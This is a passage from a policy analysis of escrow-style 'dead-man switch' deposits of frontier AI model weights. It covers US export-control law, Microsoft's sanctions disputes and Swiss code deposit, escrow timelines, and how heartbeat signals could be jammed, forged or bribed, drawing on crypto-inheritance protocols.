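### The authority behind the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of civilian technology with military uses, let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular buyers, but applying one to every foreigner in the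 world was new.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers exports that might serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter restricted people from every country and did not identify the military intelligence uses it was meant to prevent. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

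The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as another part of the same law requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

A harder legal question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model over the internet. The user sends and receives text, while the weights stay on the company's machines. The Harvard essay finds the government's position weak. The regulations count showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the exporter releases the technology itself. In 2016 the bureau wrote that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside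 the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members believed existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to a slow release, because foreign laboratories can use its answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled person can work backwards from ordinary software to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. Rozenshtein also considers whether some answers, such as those that would help an attacker, might themselves count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all use only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on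 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

### Whether releasing the key would be an export

These doubts about the government's power over the service mostly don't apply to the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. The Harvard essay also says that access to them is probably a release. A country that lost hosted access might therefore have a good argument that the order was unlawful, but a much weaker argument for receiving the deposited weights while the order was in force.

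Neither analysis discusses decryption keys, but the same reasoning suggests that handing a key to a foreign government would probably count as releasing the weights, even if the encrypted file had been in that country for years. A foreign custodian who holds the file has only potential access to the model, because the file reveals nothing without the key. Receiving the key makes that access actual. Splitting the key is unlikely to change this, because the four custodians who supply their shares know what the shares will decrypt.

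Sending the encrypted file abroad may itself be an export, but the supplier would do that when it made the deposit, while relations were good. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden administration rule to control the weights of advanced models, so until 12 June 2026 Anthropic might not have needed a special licence for a deposit with an ally. After that date, the letter required one for any export, re-export or transfer within a country.

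The letter was addressed to Anthropic, so an American custodian could argue that it did not apply to anyone else. But few would risk prosecution on that argument, and Commerce could quickly send each custodian its own letter. An American custodian who received one would have to either keep its share and break its promise to the beneficiary, or hand over the share and risk criminal penalties. The agreement could excuse custodians who are under a legal order, but the beneficiary would still not get its model.

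The earlier rule that no single government should have authority over four of the seven custodians is too weak. Suppose three are American and obey the order, and each of the other four has a 20% chance of being unreachable or refusing to act, as in the earlier example. All four would have to act, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

| American custodians, out of 7 | Others who must act | Chance of a missed release |
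|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 26% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 59% |

A deposit from an American supplier is safest with no American custodians. Even that may not be enough, since the June letter also covered re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another. A foundation in Switzerland that sent its share to a ministry in France might have broken American law as Commerce understood it. Whether the United States could enforce this would depend on what staff, property or business the foundation had there.

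The only clean solution is advance approval from the US government. The June letters show that this is technically simple. On 26 June, Commerce exempted the organisations on its list from the licence requirement with one sentence and an annex, and an access agreement could come with a similar document naming the beneficiary. But a government can withdraw a licence just as easily. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change". A treaty would be harder to withdraw from quickly. Without such consent, a dead-man switch for an American model would work only if enough custodians were willing and able to defy the United States.

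### Reactions in Europe and Washington

European leaders met both President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France, which began days after the shutdown. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, they did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Europe had no part in the negotiation that mattered, which was between Anthropic and the White House.

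RUSI expects the shutdown to strengthen an existing move towards European technology. The European Commission had just announced a package that included support for open-source AI and a proposed law on cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK had announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence. It also expects other countries to rely more on openly published models, many of them Chinese.

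Critics in Washington had the same worry. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. He says this happened with night vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. In August 2026, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* from Senator Schiff's office warned that allied partners would plan around American models if they could lose access at any time without notice.

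Buying from a second American company would have given customers little protection. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), expected customers to conclude that the US government could also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that by the time Fable 5 returned, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

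## Sanctions disputes and Microsoft's code deposit in Switzerland

The June 2026 order cut off everyone's access to two models, so service had clearly stopped. But sanctions usually name particular people or companies, so a supplier can obey them while still serving the rest of the country. Microsoft had two such disputes in 2025, one over a court official's email and one over an Indian oil refiner's software. That year it also promised European governments that it would fight suspension orders and deposit a copy of its code in Switzerland. The custodians of an AI model's weights would face many of the same problems, though none of these events involved model weights.

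### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The order barred American companies from providing services to Khan, according to Satariano and Smialek (2025). On 15 May, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

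Microsoft disputes part of this. In a statement to Danish media on 28 May, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft therefore accepted that Khan had lost his account, but did not say who had switched it off. The company later told Satariano and Smialek that it had decided on the suspension in consultation with the court, and that it had since changed its policies. It also gave evidence on the matter to a committee of British MPs, then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked for the record to be corrected. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft maintains that the court decided which users had access.

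Microsoft has not published the date of the disconnection, which must fall between the February order and the Associated Press report in May. No one appears to have reported that Khan got the account back, so the length of the cutoff is unknown.

If the court did switch off the account itself, perhaps to protect the service for everyone else, custodians would have had even less information. They would have seen a customer removing one of its own users, which organisations do every day, although the cause would still have been a foreign government's order.

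### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy operates India's second-largest single-site refinery, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara in a new round of measures against Russia, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Nayara complained that it had lost its own data as well as software it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction. The court issued notice of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025). The court then closed the case but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

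Only the suspension's end date is clear. ThePrint reports that it began on the same Monday, which would make it about two days long. An earlier start seems more likely, because Nayara would otherwise have lost its software, prepared a lawsuit and obtained a court notice in a single day. The suspension followed the sanctions, so it lasted at most about 12 days.

Microsoft made the decision to suspend Nayara's service. The EU had sanctioned Nayara, but there is no public sign that anyone ordered Microsoft to stop serving it. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes a statement in which Nayara blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Microsoft did not explain why it restored the service. The lawsuit may have been the reason, but Bizz Buzz's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara Energy amid EU sanctions* reports that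 the company also told reporters it was discussing the continuity of the service with the EU.

The case shows little about how much harm a software cutoff can do. Nayara had to scale back operations at its refinery at the time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. After the services were restored, Nayara reported no disruption to its business.

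### One user among thousands

A heartbeat that tracked whether India had service would have correctly continued throughout the Nayara dispute. One that tracked the International Criminal Court's Microsoft services would also have correctly continued when the court's prosecutor lost access, because the court itself still had service.

Testing more accounts would help only a little. If an agreement protects 10,000 accounts and the supplier closes one, custodians who test 100 at random have a 1% chance of including the closed account. If they draw a new sample every week for a year, the chance rises to about 41%. The closure would be even harder to detect from the beneficiary's signed receipts, since the total number of answered requests would fall by about 0.01%. The person who lost the account would notice the same morning, so the custodians need a way for users to complain to them directly.

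A confirmed complaint would still be a poor reason to release a frontier model. The release would do as much harm as if the whole country had lost service, but it would remedy only one person's loss. However, some users matter far more than their share of the traffic. A supplier could also cut off important users one at a time, first the central bank and then the defence ministry a month later, without service ever falling below a national minimum.

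The agreement could list the institutions whose loss counts as a cutoff of the whole country, and add up all the other users that the supplier removes over a year. It would need a smaller remedy for a single person or company that loses access, such as a payment or the right to use the service through a government account. A supplier might refuse to allow use through a government account, seeing it as a way around the sanctions.

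Releasing the weights would also not have restored what Nayara said it had lost, because a model file contains none of the customer's documents, saved conversations or settings. A country that relies on a hosted model therefore needs its own backups of these, even if it has a switch.

### Early compliance and disputed law

A supplier that keeps serving a sanctioned customer risks heavy government penalties. If it stops too soon, it usually risks only a claim for breach of contract. A cautious legal department will therefore tend to stop the service before studying the sanctions.

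A switch that required a government order addressed to the supplier would not respond to cutoffs of this kind. It makes more sense for the switch to depend on whether the supplier deliberately denied service, whatever its reason, and to allow a short time for the supplier to reverse the decision before releasing the weights. The threat of losing control of its weights would also give the supplier a reason to check the law before it acted.

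Nayara argued that EU sanctions did not apply under Indian or American law. It bought the services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, so a full ruling would have had to consider a European rule, an American parent company and a contract in India. Microsoft restored the services before the hearing, so the court did not need to rule. Custodians are even less suited than a court to decide such questions, but they would have to if the agreement excused the supplier for obeying valid sanctions.

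The supplier would probably insist on being excused if sanctions forced it to stop service, because its own government is unlikely to approve an agreement that penalizes the supplier for obeying that government's sanctions. The beneficiary would want no such excuse, since sanctions are one of the main things it fears. They could compromise by naming the bodies whose sanctions count. If only United Nations sanctions counted, an order from Washington alone would not excuse the supplier, although states can disagree about whether UN sanctions are in force, as they have over Iran.

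The Nayara sanctions came from the EU rather than the supplier's or customer's government, so the choice of custodians has to account for sanctions by third parties. The rule that no government should have authority over four of the seven custodians has to count the EU as a single government. Otherwise, it would allow one custodian each in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. EU sanctions bind all four, so if the EU sanctioned the beneficiary, the other three custodians could not release the key on their own.

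### Microsoft's promise to go to court

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft announced five "European digital commitments", including a promise to contest any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. It added this promise to its standard data protection terms in September 2025. According to Microsoft, the terms cover the European Commission and national, federal and regional governments in the EU, the United Kingdom and several other European states. That list does not include private companies or international bodies such as the International Criminal Court. Even if it did, an order against one official would be hard to describe as a suspension of cloud operations in Europe.

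Microsoft has not promised to keep the service running while it challenges an order in court. Unless a judge freezes the order, the company must obey it during the case or risk punishment. The June 2026 order gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply, too little time to obtain a ruling. Since June 2025 a board made up entirely of European nationals has overseen Microsoft's European data centres, but the parent company is still subject to American law.

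The promise to sue would also help custodians tell a cutoff from a technical failure. A supplier has no reason to sue its government over a broken server, so a lawsuit against a suspension order would be strong evidence of a cutoff. A supplier that had promised to sue and then said nothing would also attract suspicion. Custodians could therefore ask for a similar clause in an AI agreement, with a deadline of a few days for filing the case.

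### What would open the code deposit

Microsoft promised a second safeguard in case its legal challenge failed. It would store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use that code to keep services running. This has much the same purpose as a deposit of model weights, but Microsoft has not described anything like a heartbeat or an automatic release.

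The April announcement offers the partners' help if Microsoft "were ever required by a court to suspend services". Read literally, this excludes a sanctions order from a president or a letter from the Commerce Department, unless a court enforces it. Later wording is broader. In November 2025, Microsoft signed an agreement with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that runs a separate version of Microsoft's cloud for the German public sector. The agreement is meant to maintain services if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). According to Microsoft's overview of the arrangement, customers can move to Delos only if a non-European government has "legally restricted" Microsoft from serving them and Microsoft has stopped serving them as a result.

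The words "as a result" require a causal link between the order and the loss of service, which a missing heartbeat cannot establish. A technical outage would not meet the conditions because no government caused it. If Microsoft kept the service running while it fought an order, the second condition would not be met. Sanctions imposed by the EU would never count. A precautionary stop would be hard to classify because Microsoft might mistakenly believe that the law restricted it.

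Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly who would decide whether the conditions were met. It would be the first to know whether it had received an order and stopped the service, so in practice the process may depend on its cooperation. Relying on that cooperation might be enough if Microsoft wants to keep its European customers, but it would be much less reliable if the government that ordered the cutoff also told the company not to help Delos.

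### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not specify which code the Swiss repository would hold, as The Stack noted at the time in *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans*. Microsoft also does not appear to have disclosed who runs the repository, how often it updates the copies, or whether any partner has built a working service from them. It is unclear whether the deposit includes any AI model weights.

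The repository may not exist yet. On a page for Swiss customers dated February 2026, Microsoft (2026) still said it "will store" the code in Switzerland. Two months later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reviewed the company's progress in *One year on*. They report that the promise to go to court is now binding in government contracts and that the partnership with Delos has begun, but do not mention the Swiss deposit. The company may have built the repository without announcing it, or it may now rely on the agreement with Delos. That agreement gives Delos access to the source code of Microsoft's cloud services, according to ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP*.

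Borghem (2025), in *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"*, dismissed the package as the appearance of meaningful action and some of its claims as old news. He works for Cleura, a European cloud company that competes with Microsoft, but the missing details support part of his criticism, because without them outsiders cannot judge whether the deposit would work. A country that accepted a deposit of weights on the same terms would not know whether the file was current or complete. The tests in the reference design would address this by comparing the deposited model with the one in use.

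Microsoft's plan improves on the reference design by naming an organisation that could use the code. Delos has data centres in Germany and staff who already run Microsoft's software. A ministry that received only the code could do very little with it, just as it could do very little with weights but no chips or engineers. But customers would have to migrate to Delos, and if Microsoft's service had already stopped, they might be unable to reach the data they needed to move. Microsoft offers the option only to public bodies and highly regulated customers, so most companies would have to find their own substitute.

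Mistakenly opening the code would probably do less harm than mistakenly releasing a frontier model's weights. Microsoft already lets qualified government authorities review its source code at secure centres. Delos is also an established business with a continuing relationship with Microsoft, so it has a strong reason to respect the limits on its use of the code. A government that had just received the weights of a model it could not otherwise obtain might lose much less by breaking its promise.

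### How ordinary software escrow handles an objection

In software escrow, the agent holds the supplier's source code, and the contract lists the events that entitle the customer to receive it. These usually include the supplier's bankruptcy, the closure of its business and a serious failure to maintain the software.

The terms vary, but a typical release starts with a written request from the customer. The agent sends a copy to the supplier, which has a fixed time to object, often ten working days. If the supplier doesn't reply, the agent releases the code. If it objects, the agent holds the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

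Ordinary escrow therefore also releases the deposit if the supplier doesn't respond, but only after someone has requested it, and the supplier can stop the release with a single letter. A closed company is unlikely to send one, but in a political cutoff the supplier would have good reason to object, and its government could order it to.

### What the delay costs and which errors it prevents

The harm to a country depends on how quickly the deposited model loses its advantage. Suppose the supplier deposits a new frontier model on the day of the cutoff, and openly published models catch up after four months (122 days), in line with the average lag that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. The customer requests the deposit at once, waits ten working days (two weeks), and then goes through an ordinary arbitration that takes another 90 days. The 90 days is an assumption, and a complicated arbitration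 could take much longer.

| Procedure | Days from cutoff to release | Days of advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-man switch with a 7-day timeout and 3 days' deliberation | 10 | 112 |
| Escrow without an objection | 14 | 108 |
| Escrow with an objection and a 14-day arbitration | 28 | 94 |
| Escrow with an objection and a 90-day arbitration | 104 | 18 |

With the longer arbitration, the country would spend more than three months without the model and then receive one only slightly better than those it could download for free. A supplier could cause this with a weak objection, because the deposit would lose most of its value before the objection failed.

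In return, the procedure prevents most false releases from technical faults. After an ordinary outage, the supplier would restore the service and write to the agent well before the two weeks ended. A beneficiary that withheld its receipts to obtain the weights would have to defend its claim before an arbitrator, with the supplier present. Disputes like Nayara's would also go to someone qualified to interpret sanctions law. Nayara had its services back well within two weeks of going to court, so the deposit would have stayed closed even if Microsoft had never replied.

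Two weeks would not always be long enough to prevent an unnecessary release, since the June 2026 shutdown lasted more than 18 days.

An agreement for AI weights could still let the supplier object to a release, but settle the dispute faster. The supplier would have to send evidence with its objection, such as logs that the custodians could check against their own tests. Both sides would choose the arbitrator in advance, and the arbitrator would have 14 days to decide whether the supplier had deliberately withheld the promised service and whether the agreement excused it. If the supplier's government barred the supplier from taking part, the arbitrator would decide without it.

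This shorter procedure would take 28 days. In the earlier example of temporary and permanent cutoffs, the custodians had to wait 31 days to be 90% sure that a cutoff was permanent. If they accept that threshold, they can hold the arbitration during those 31 days without making the beneficiary wait longer.

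## Attacks on the heartbeat and what crypto-inheritance switches show

The missing signals described so far were caused by broken software, safety decisions, government orders and cautious lawyers. Someone could also stop a signal on purpose to trigger a dead-man switch, which acts when an expected message doesn't arrive. No AI supplier is known to operate such a switch, so there are no recorded attacks on one. The most similar switches in use pass cryptocurrency to heirs when the owner dies, and researchers have studied how people might cheat them.

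### Who gains from a false silence

The beneficiary has the most obvious motive for an attack, since it could obtain a frontier model by staging an outage. It also controls some of the evidence, because it signs the receipts and may run the national network. The temptation is greatest when the agreement is about to expire, because the beneficiary then has little service left to lose.

Outsiders' motives depend on who would receive the weights. If the custodians would publish them, a criminal group, a rival laboratory or a hostile state could get the model, and any of them might pay for an attack. If only the beneficiary can open the file, as in the reference design, an outsider gains nothing directly but might hope to steal the model later from a ministry with weaker security than the supplier's. A competitor might also want to ruin the supplier's business.

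An intruder in the supplier's network could demand a ransom by threatening to stop the heartbeats, even if the intruder had no use for the model. If the heartbeats stopped, the supplier would permanently lose its most valuable asset.

After a real cutoff, the supplier has the opposite motive, which is to keep signing heartbeats so that the weights stay locked.

### Jamming a signal and forging one

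In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest discuss weapons and other assets that would lock or unlock themselves when sensors detected an attack. They note that an attacker can often fake the absence of a signal just by jamming it, which means blocking or overloading the channel that carries it. Faking the presence of a signal may be harder, because it may require forged sensor evidence or a false message with a valid cryptographic signature.

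A dead-man switch releases the weights when heartbeats stop, so an attacker who wants a release has the easier task of blocking them. Signatures prevent people from forging heartbeats, but not from blocking them. Someone who wants the weights to stay locked after a cutoff has to send a false heartbeat, which would be hard for a stranger but easy for the supplier, because it holds the signing key. The reference design therefore needs the beneficiary's receipts and the custodians' test queries to catch either fraud.

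Patell and Guest add an exception for physical sensors, such as those that detect radar or seismic waves, where creating a false signal may be easier than completely suppressing a real one. This would matter if, for example, custodians used a data centre's power consumption as evidence of service. A supplier that had cut off the beneficiary could keep consumption normal by running other work.

They also warn that each side will argue for trigger conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. Narrow conditions that a simple mechanism can check may be easier to agree on and harder to cheat. For example, custodians can automate a check of whether a signed message arrived by noon. But a release should depend on whether a government has deliberately ended a country's access, which a simple mechanism can't check.

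### Inheritance switches that wait for silence

Anyone who knows the private key to a cryptocurrency account can spend its money. If the owner dies without sharing the key, the money is lost, but heirs who receive the key early can spend the money immediately. Several services solve this with an inactivity timer. In Wizardsardine's *Liana*, a Bitcoin wallet, the owner's key always works, while other keys start working only after a period of inactivity. In the developer's example, any two of the owner's spouse and two children can spend the money after 12 months, and a third party can after 15 months. The Bitcoin network enforces the delays, so nobody has to decide whether the owner is dead.

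In a Liana inheritance wallet, the owner's payments act as the heartbeat. According to *Automatically Refresh Liana Inheritance Timelocks with Payjoin*, most coins stay unspent for months or years, so users have to move theirs periodically just to restart the timer. The article describes a way to do this automatically whenever the owner receives a payment. The same approach would suit a switch for weights, because a heartbeat produced by ordinary use, such as a signed receipt, is less likely to stop while the service is still running.

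In *Inheritance and Blockchain*, Prost (2022) objects that a dead-man switch demands constant vigilance and can be set off by anything that keeps the owner offline, such as a coma or an enemy's deliberate interference. He makes the objection more precise in a later paper, writing that these switches respond to the owner's silence rather than the owner's death. A short timer might hand over the estate of someone who is travelling or in hospital, while a long one delays every legitimate inheritance.

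The agreement could reduce missed releases of weights by using two delays, as Liana does. It could let any four of the seven custodians release the weights after one month of silence, and any three after three months, in case some had closed or refused to act. In the earlier example, this would cut the chance of a missed release from 3.3% to about 0.5%, but it would raise the chance of a false release from 0.02% to 0.38%. It would also be harder to enforce than Liana's delays, because if three shares are enough to rebuild the key, three dishonest custodians can do so on the first day.

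Sarcophagus is closer to a switch for weights because it releases a file instead of money. *On the Heritage of Crypto Assets* (Prost, 2022) describes how the owner encrypts the file with the recipient's public key, then adds an outer layer of encryption that a paid operator, called an archaeologist, can remove. If the owner doesn't renew the outer layer by each set date, the archaeologist removes it and the recipient decrypts the file. The inner layer keeps the archaeologist from reading the file, but an attacker who blocked the renewal could still cause an early release to the recipient.

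Another company, Ternoa, looks for positive evidence of death in local government registers. Prost considers this less safe than a distributed system, because an attacker could hack the register or bribe an official. A switch that waited for a published government order would have a similar weakness, because the government that imposed the cutoff could keep the order private. The US Commerce Department is allowed to do this with the kind of letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026.

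### Witnesses who stake money

Prost's own proposal, the Tales From the Crypt Protocol, ignores silence until somebody claims that the owner has died. The 2022 version works as follows:

1. The owner publishes an announcement with their legal name, a deposit account, the amount of money that will count as a report of death, and the length of a deliberation period. The owner also publishes an encrypted will that links the name to a secret account. Participants called registrars put up bail and hold shares of the will's key.
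2. When the owner dies, witnesses report the death by sending money to the deposit account. Anyone can be a witness.
3. The deliberation period starts when the total reaches the announced amount.
4. If the owner's secret account makes a payment during that period, the owner is alive. The process stops, and the owner can keep the witnesses' money.
5. If the account makes no payment, the registrars decrypt the will and the network records the death. The witnesses get their money back with a fee.

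A living owner can stay silent for ten years without triggering the switch, because silence counts only from when other people risk money on the claim until the deliberation period ends.

A rich witness could start the process alone to collect the fees. Normally the owner would respond and the witness would lose the money, but Prost acknowledges the danger when illness or another problem keeps the owner from responding. He suggests requiring several payments spread over time. Requiring several at once would achieve little, because one person can open many accounts.

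The owner can also cheat the witnesses. Before dying, the owner gives an accomplice the key to a nearly empty account. After the witnesses truthfully report the death, the accomplice makes a payment from the account as false proof of life and takes the witnesses' money. Prost sees no way to prevent this, because the owner can give someone else any secret used to prove that the owner is alive.

If a beneficiary had to stake money to claim a cutoff, a supplier could similarly interrupt the service, wait for the claim, then restore access and collect the stake. Lost stakes should therefore go to a neutral fund. The agreement should also refund a claimant who was right about a cutoff that later ended. For example, a country that made a claim on 13 June 2026 would have been right, even though Fable 5 came back 18 days later.

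### A confirmation step in the revised protocol

Under the 2022 protocol, an owner in hospital who cannot answer a false alarm is declared dead. In Prost's revision, dated November 2026, an unanswered false alarm normally lapses.

The will's key now depends on both a secret that the registrars publish after the deliberation period and a measurement of a glass disc with a random microscopic surface. A workshop makes three to five identical discs from a master, then destroys the master. The owner keeps one disc and gives the others to custodians.

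After the registrars publish their secret, a custodian must measure a disc and publish the complete key. If nobody does so within a second, much longer period, the process ends and the witnesses get their money back, minus a fee. A custodian who knows the owner is alive leaves the disc in its safe, so an attacker who blocks the owner's reply still needs someone with access to a disc to measure it and publish the key.

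| Attack | 2022 protocol | Revised protocol | Equivalent for a switch that releases weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid false alarm while the owner cannot respond | Succeeds | Fails unless the attacker also has access to a disc | A false claim of a cutoff while the supplier cannot reach the custodians |
| Paid false alarm to expose the owner's secret account | Succeeds if the registrars decrypt the will to check the account | Fails | A false alarm that leads custodians to hand over shares, which the attacker keeps for later |
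| Censored proof of life | Succeeds | Succeeds only with access to a disc, which a dishonest custodian has | Jammed heartbeats, with help from custodians who want a release |
| Stolen proof-of-life key | The thief can take the assets directly | The thief can block the inheritance and take the witnesses' money | False heartbeats after a real cutoff |
| Owner and accomplice cheat the witnesses | Succeeds | Succeeds | A staged interruption to collect stakes |

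Prost's revision created part of the problem with stolen keys by moving the proof of life to the public deposit account, which has its own key. He made the change to keep the owner's main account secret during a false alarm. He suggests computing the deposit account's key when needed from the disc and a number that only the owner knows, so that nobody has to store it. A thief who stole a supplier's heartbeat key could cause a missed release but not a false one. Even then, the thief would have only one of the reference design's three sources of evidence.

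Prost calls his security arguments informal, and nobody has yet modelled mathematically how witnesses, registrars and the people who run the blockchain would behave. Nobody has built the disc either, so its figures are design estimates, including the few hours a well-equipped laboratory would need to copy one side. A switch for weights could use the confirmation step without the disc, since custodians could confirm with signatures or key shares. The lack of a working disc therefore matters less here than the untested assumption that custodians will confirm real events and ignore false ones.

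### Paying to keep a message out

The revision still partly depends on the owner's reply arriving in time. Prost recommends a deliberation period of several weeks, on the assumption that blocking a message for longer costs an attacker more. Other research shows that this is true only under some conditions.

On a blockchain, participants called miners or validators take turns adding blocks of transactions, and each chooses which transactions to include. An attacker could pay them to leave out a proof of life. Custodians would face the same risk if they used a public blockchain as a shared record of heartbeats.

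*MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) studied a common type of contract that pays Alice if she reveals a secret before a deadline and otherwise pays Bob. Bob can attach a large fee to his claim, and miners can collect that fee only after the deadline and only if they have left out Alice's claim.

Suppose Alice offers a fee of $1 and the smallest miner adds 1% of all blocks. The miner of the last block before the deadline can include Alice's claim and take the $1, or leave it out and keep at least a 1% chance of earning Bob's fee in the next block. If Bob offers more than $100, every miner does better by waiting. The miner of each earlier block can predict this and faces the same choice. Bob therefore pays the same bribe whether the deadline is ten blocks away or ten thousand. Tsabary and colleagues found an opportunity on a live network where a $2 bribe could have earned about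 $25,000, although this was not a recorded theft.

That result requires every miner to plan ahead. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) also considers miners who take the best fee available now. If these miners add 2% of blocks, there is only about a 5% chance that they add none of the next 144, which take about a day on Bitcoin. Under this assumption, the contract resists bribes of up to 36 times Alice's fee. A longer period therefore helps if a few participants ignore bribes, because one of them is more likely to add a block in that time.

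Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, calculate the cost when every block producer considers only the current block and the attacker must outbid the defender each time. Let T be the number of blocks before the deadline, N the number of messages the defender must get through, and D the defender's budget. The attacker can guarantee success only with a budget of at least

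D × (T − N + 1) / N.

They apply this to Arbitrum, a system that runs transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and settles disputes on it. A one-week dispute period contains about 50,000 blocks, and the honest side may need to send 60 messages. The attacker would have to spend about 832 times the defender's budget, so a defender with $12 million could protect about $10 billion. If 20 block producers could each include a given message, the attacker would have to pay all of them, and the defender would need less than $1 million.

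The reference design cancels an alarm only after several heartbeats in a row, which makes it easier for an attacker to keep the alarm going. If the supplier sends one heartbeat an hour for 72 hours and the design requires six in a row, the attacker only has to block every sixth heartbeat, or 12 in total. If any six heartbeats were enough, consecutive or not, the attacker would have to block 67, and if one were enough, all 72.

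The custodians could keep the requirement but accept late heartbeats if receipts or test results show service during the same hours. The supplier could then deliver a whole day's records by courier, so blocking a few messages would achieve nothing.

### The price of several channels

The supplier could sign each heartbeat once and send identical copies over the internet, a satellite link and a telephone line. This would make jamming harder without making forgery easier, because every copy would carry the same signature.

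*Price of Censorship* (2026) measures a message's protection by dividing the cost of the bribes needed to suppress it by the cost of sending it. A message that costs $10 to suppress is well protected if it costs $1 to send, but not if it costs $10. Extra copies of a heartbeat cost little to send because the message is tiny. The main expense is using separate equipment and companies for each channel, so that one attack or fault cannot stop them all.

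The custodians still need their test queries to find out whether people in the beneficiary country can use the model, because more channels for the supplier's statement don't show that. Sending the queries at random times would make them harder to block. Avarikioti and colleagues find that, under some conditions, contracts are less vulnerable to bribery when nobody can predict who will add the next block. Similarly, an attacker who knew that tests ran at noon could interfere for a few minutes a day. An attacker who didn't know the time would have to interfere all day, which ordinary users would be more likely to notice.

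### The price of long deliberation

It would be very hard to stop a supplier from delivering one signed document to seven custodians over three weeks. But the attack may not get harder as the weeks pass, because an intruder who has disabled a server can leave it off with no extra effort. The delay helps mainly because it gives engineers time to find the intrusion and custodians time to meet the supplier in person.

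If open models trail the deposited model by four months, three weeks of deliberation would use up about a sixth of that lead. The custodians could avoid this extra delay by investigating possible sabotage during the 31-day wait, which is meant to distinguish a lasting ban from a short suspension.

### The price of stakes

Requiring the beneficiary to make a claim and stake money before deliberation begins would prevent many false alarms. Even if an outsider jammed every heartbeat, the beneficiary would still have service and so no honest reason to make a claim. To trigger the switch, the outsider would have to disrupt the service itself and make the disruption look deliberate.

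Requiring a claim would delay the beneficiary only slightly, because a government that has lost access can complain the same day, whereas a dead person cannot report their own death. The process would start more like ordinary escrow, though the supplier still could not stop a release just by objecting.

To deter a dishonest beneficiary, the stake must be large enough that a false claim loses money on average. Let q be the chance that a false claim leads to release, V the value of the weights to the claimant, and S the stake. Cheating has a negative expected return when

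S > q × V / (1 − q).

If the weights are worth $1 billion to the claimant and a false claim has a 1% chance of success, the stake must exceed about $10 million to deter the claim. If better checks reduced that chance to 0.1%, about $1 million would be enough. A poor country might be unable to risk either amount during a real cutoff, while a rich state that wanted the model for its military might be willing to lose either. An international fund could lend stakes to poorer countries, but it would have to judge their claims before the custodians did.

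Prost warns that witnesses' fees must stay small, because a large payment that depends on a death gives people a reason to cause one. A large reward for reporting a cutoff could similarly encourage someone to stage one. Custodians should receive the same pay whether or not they release the weights.

### The price of disinterested confirmation

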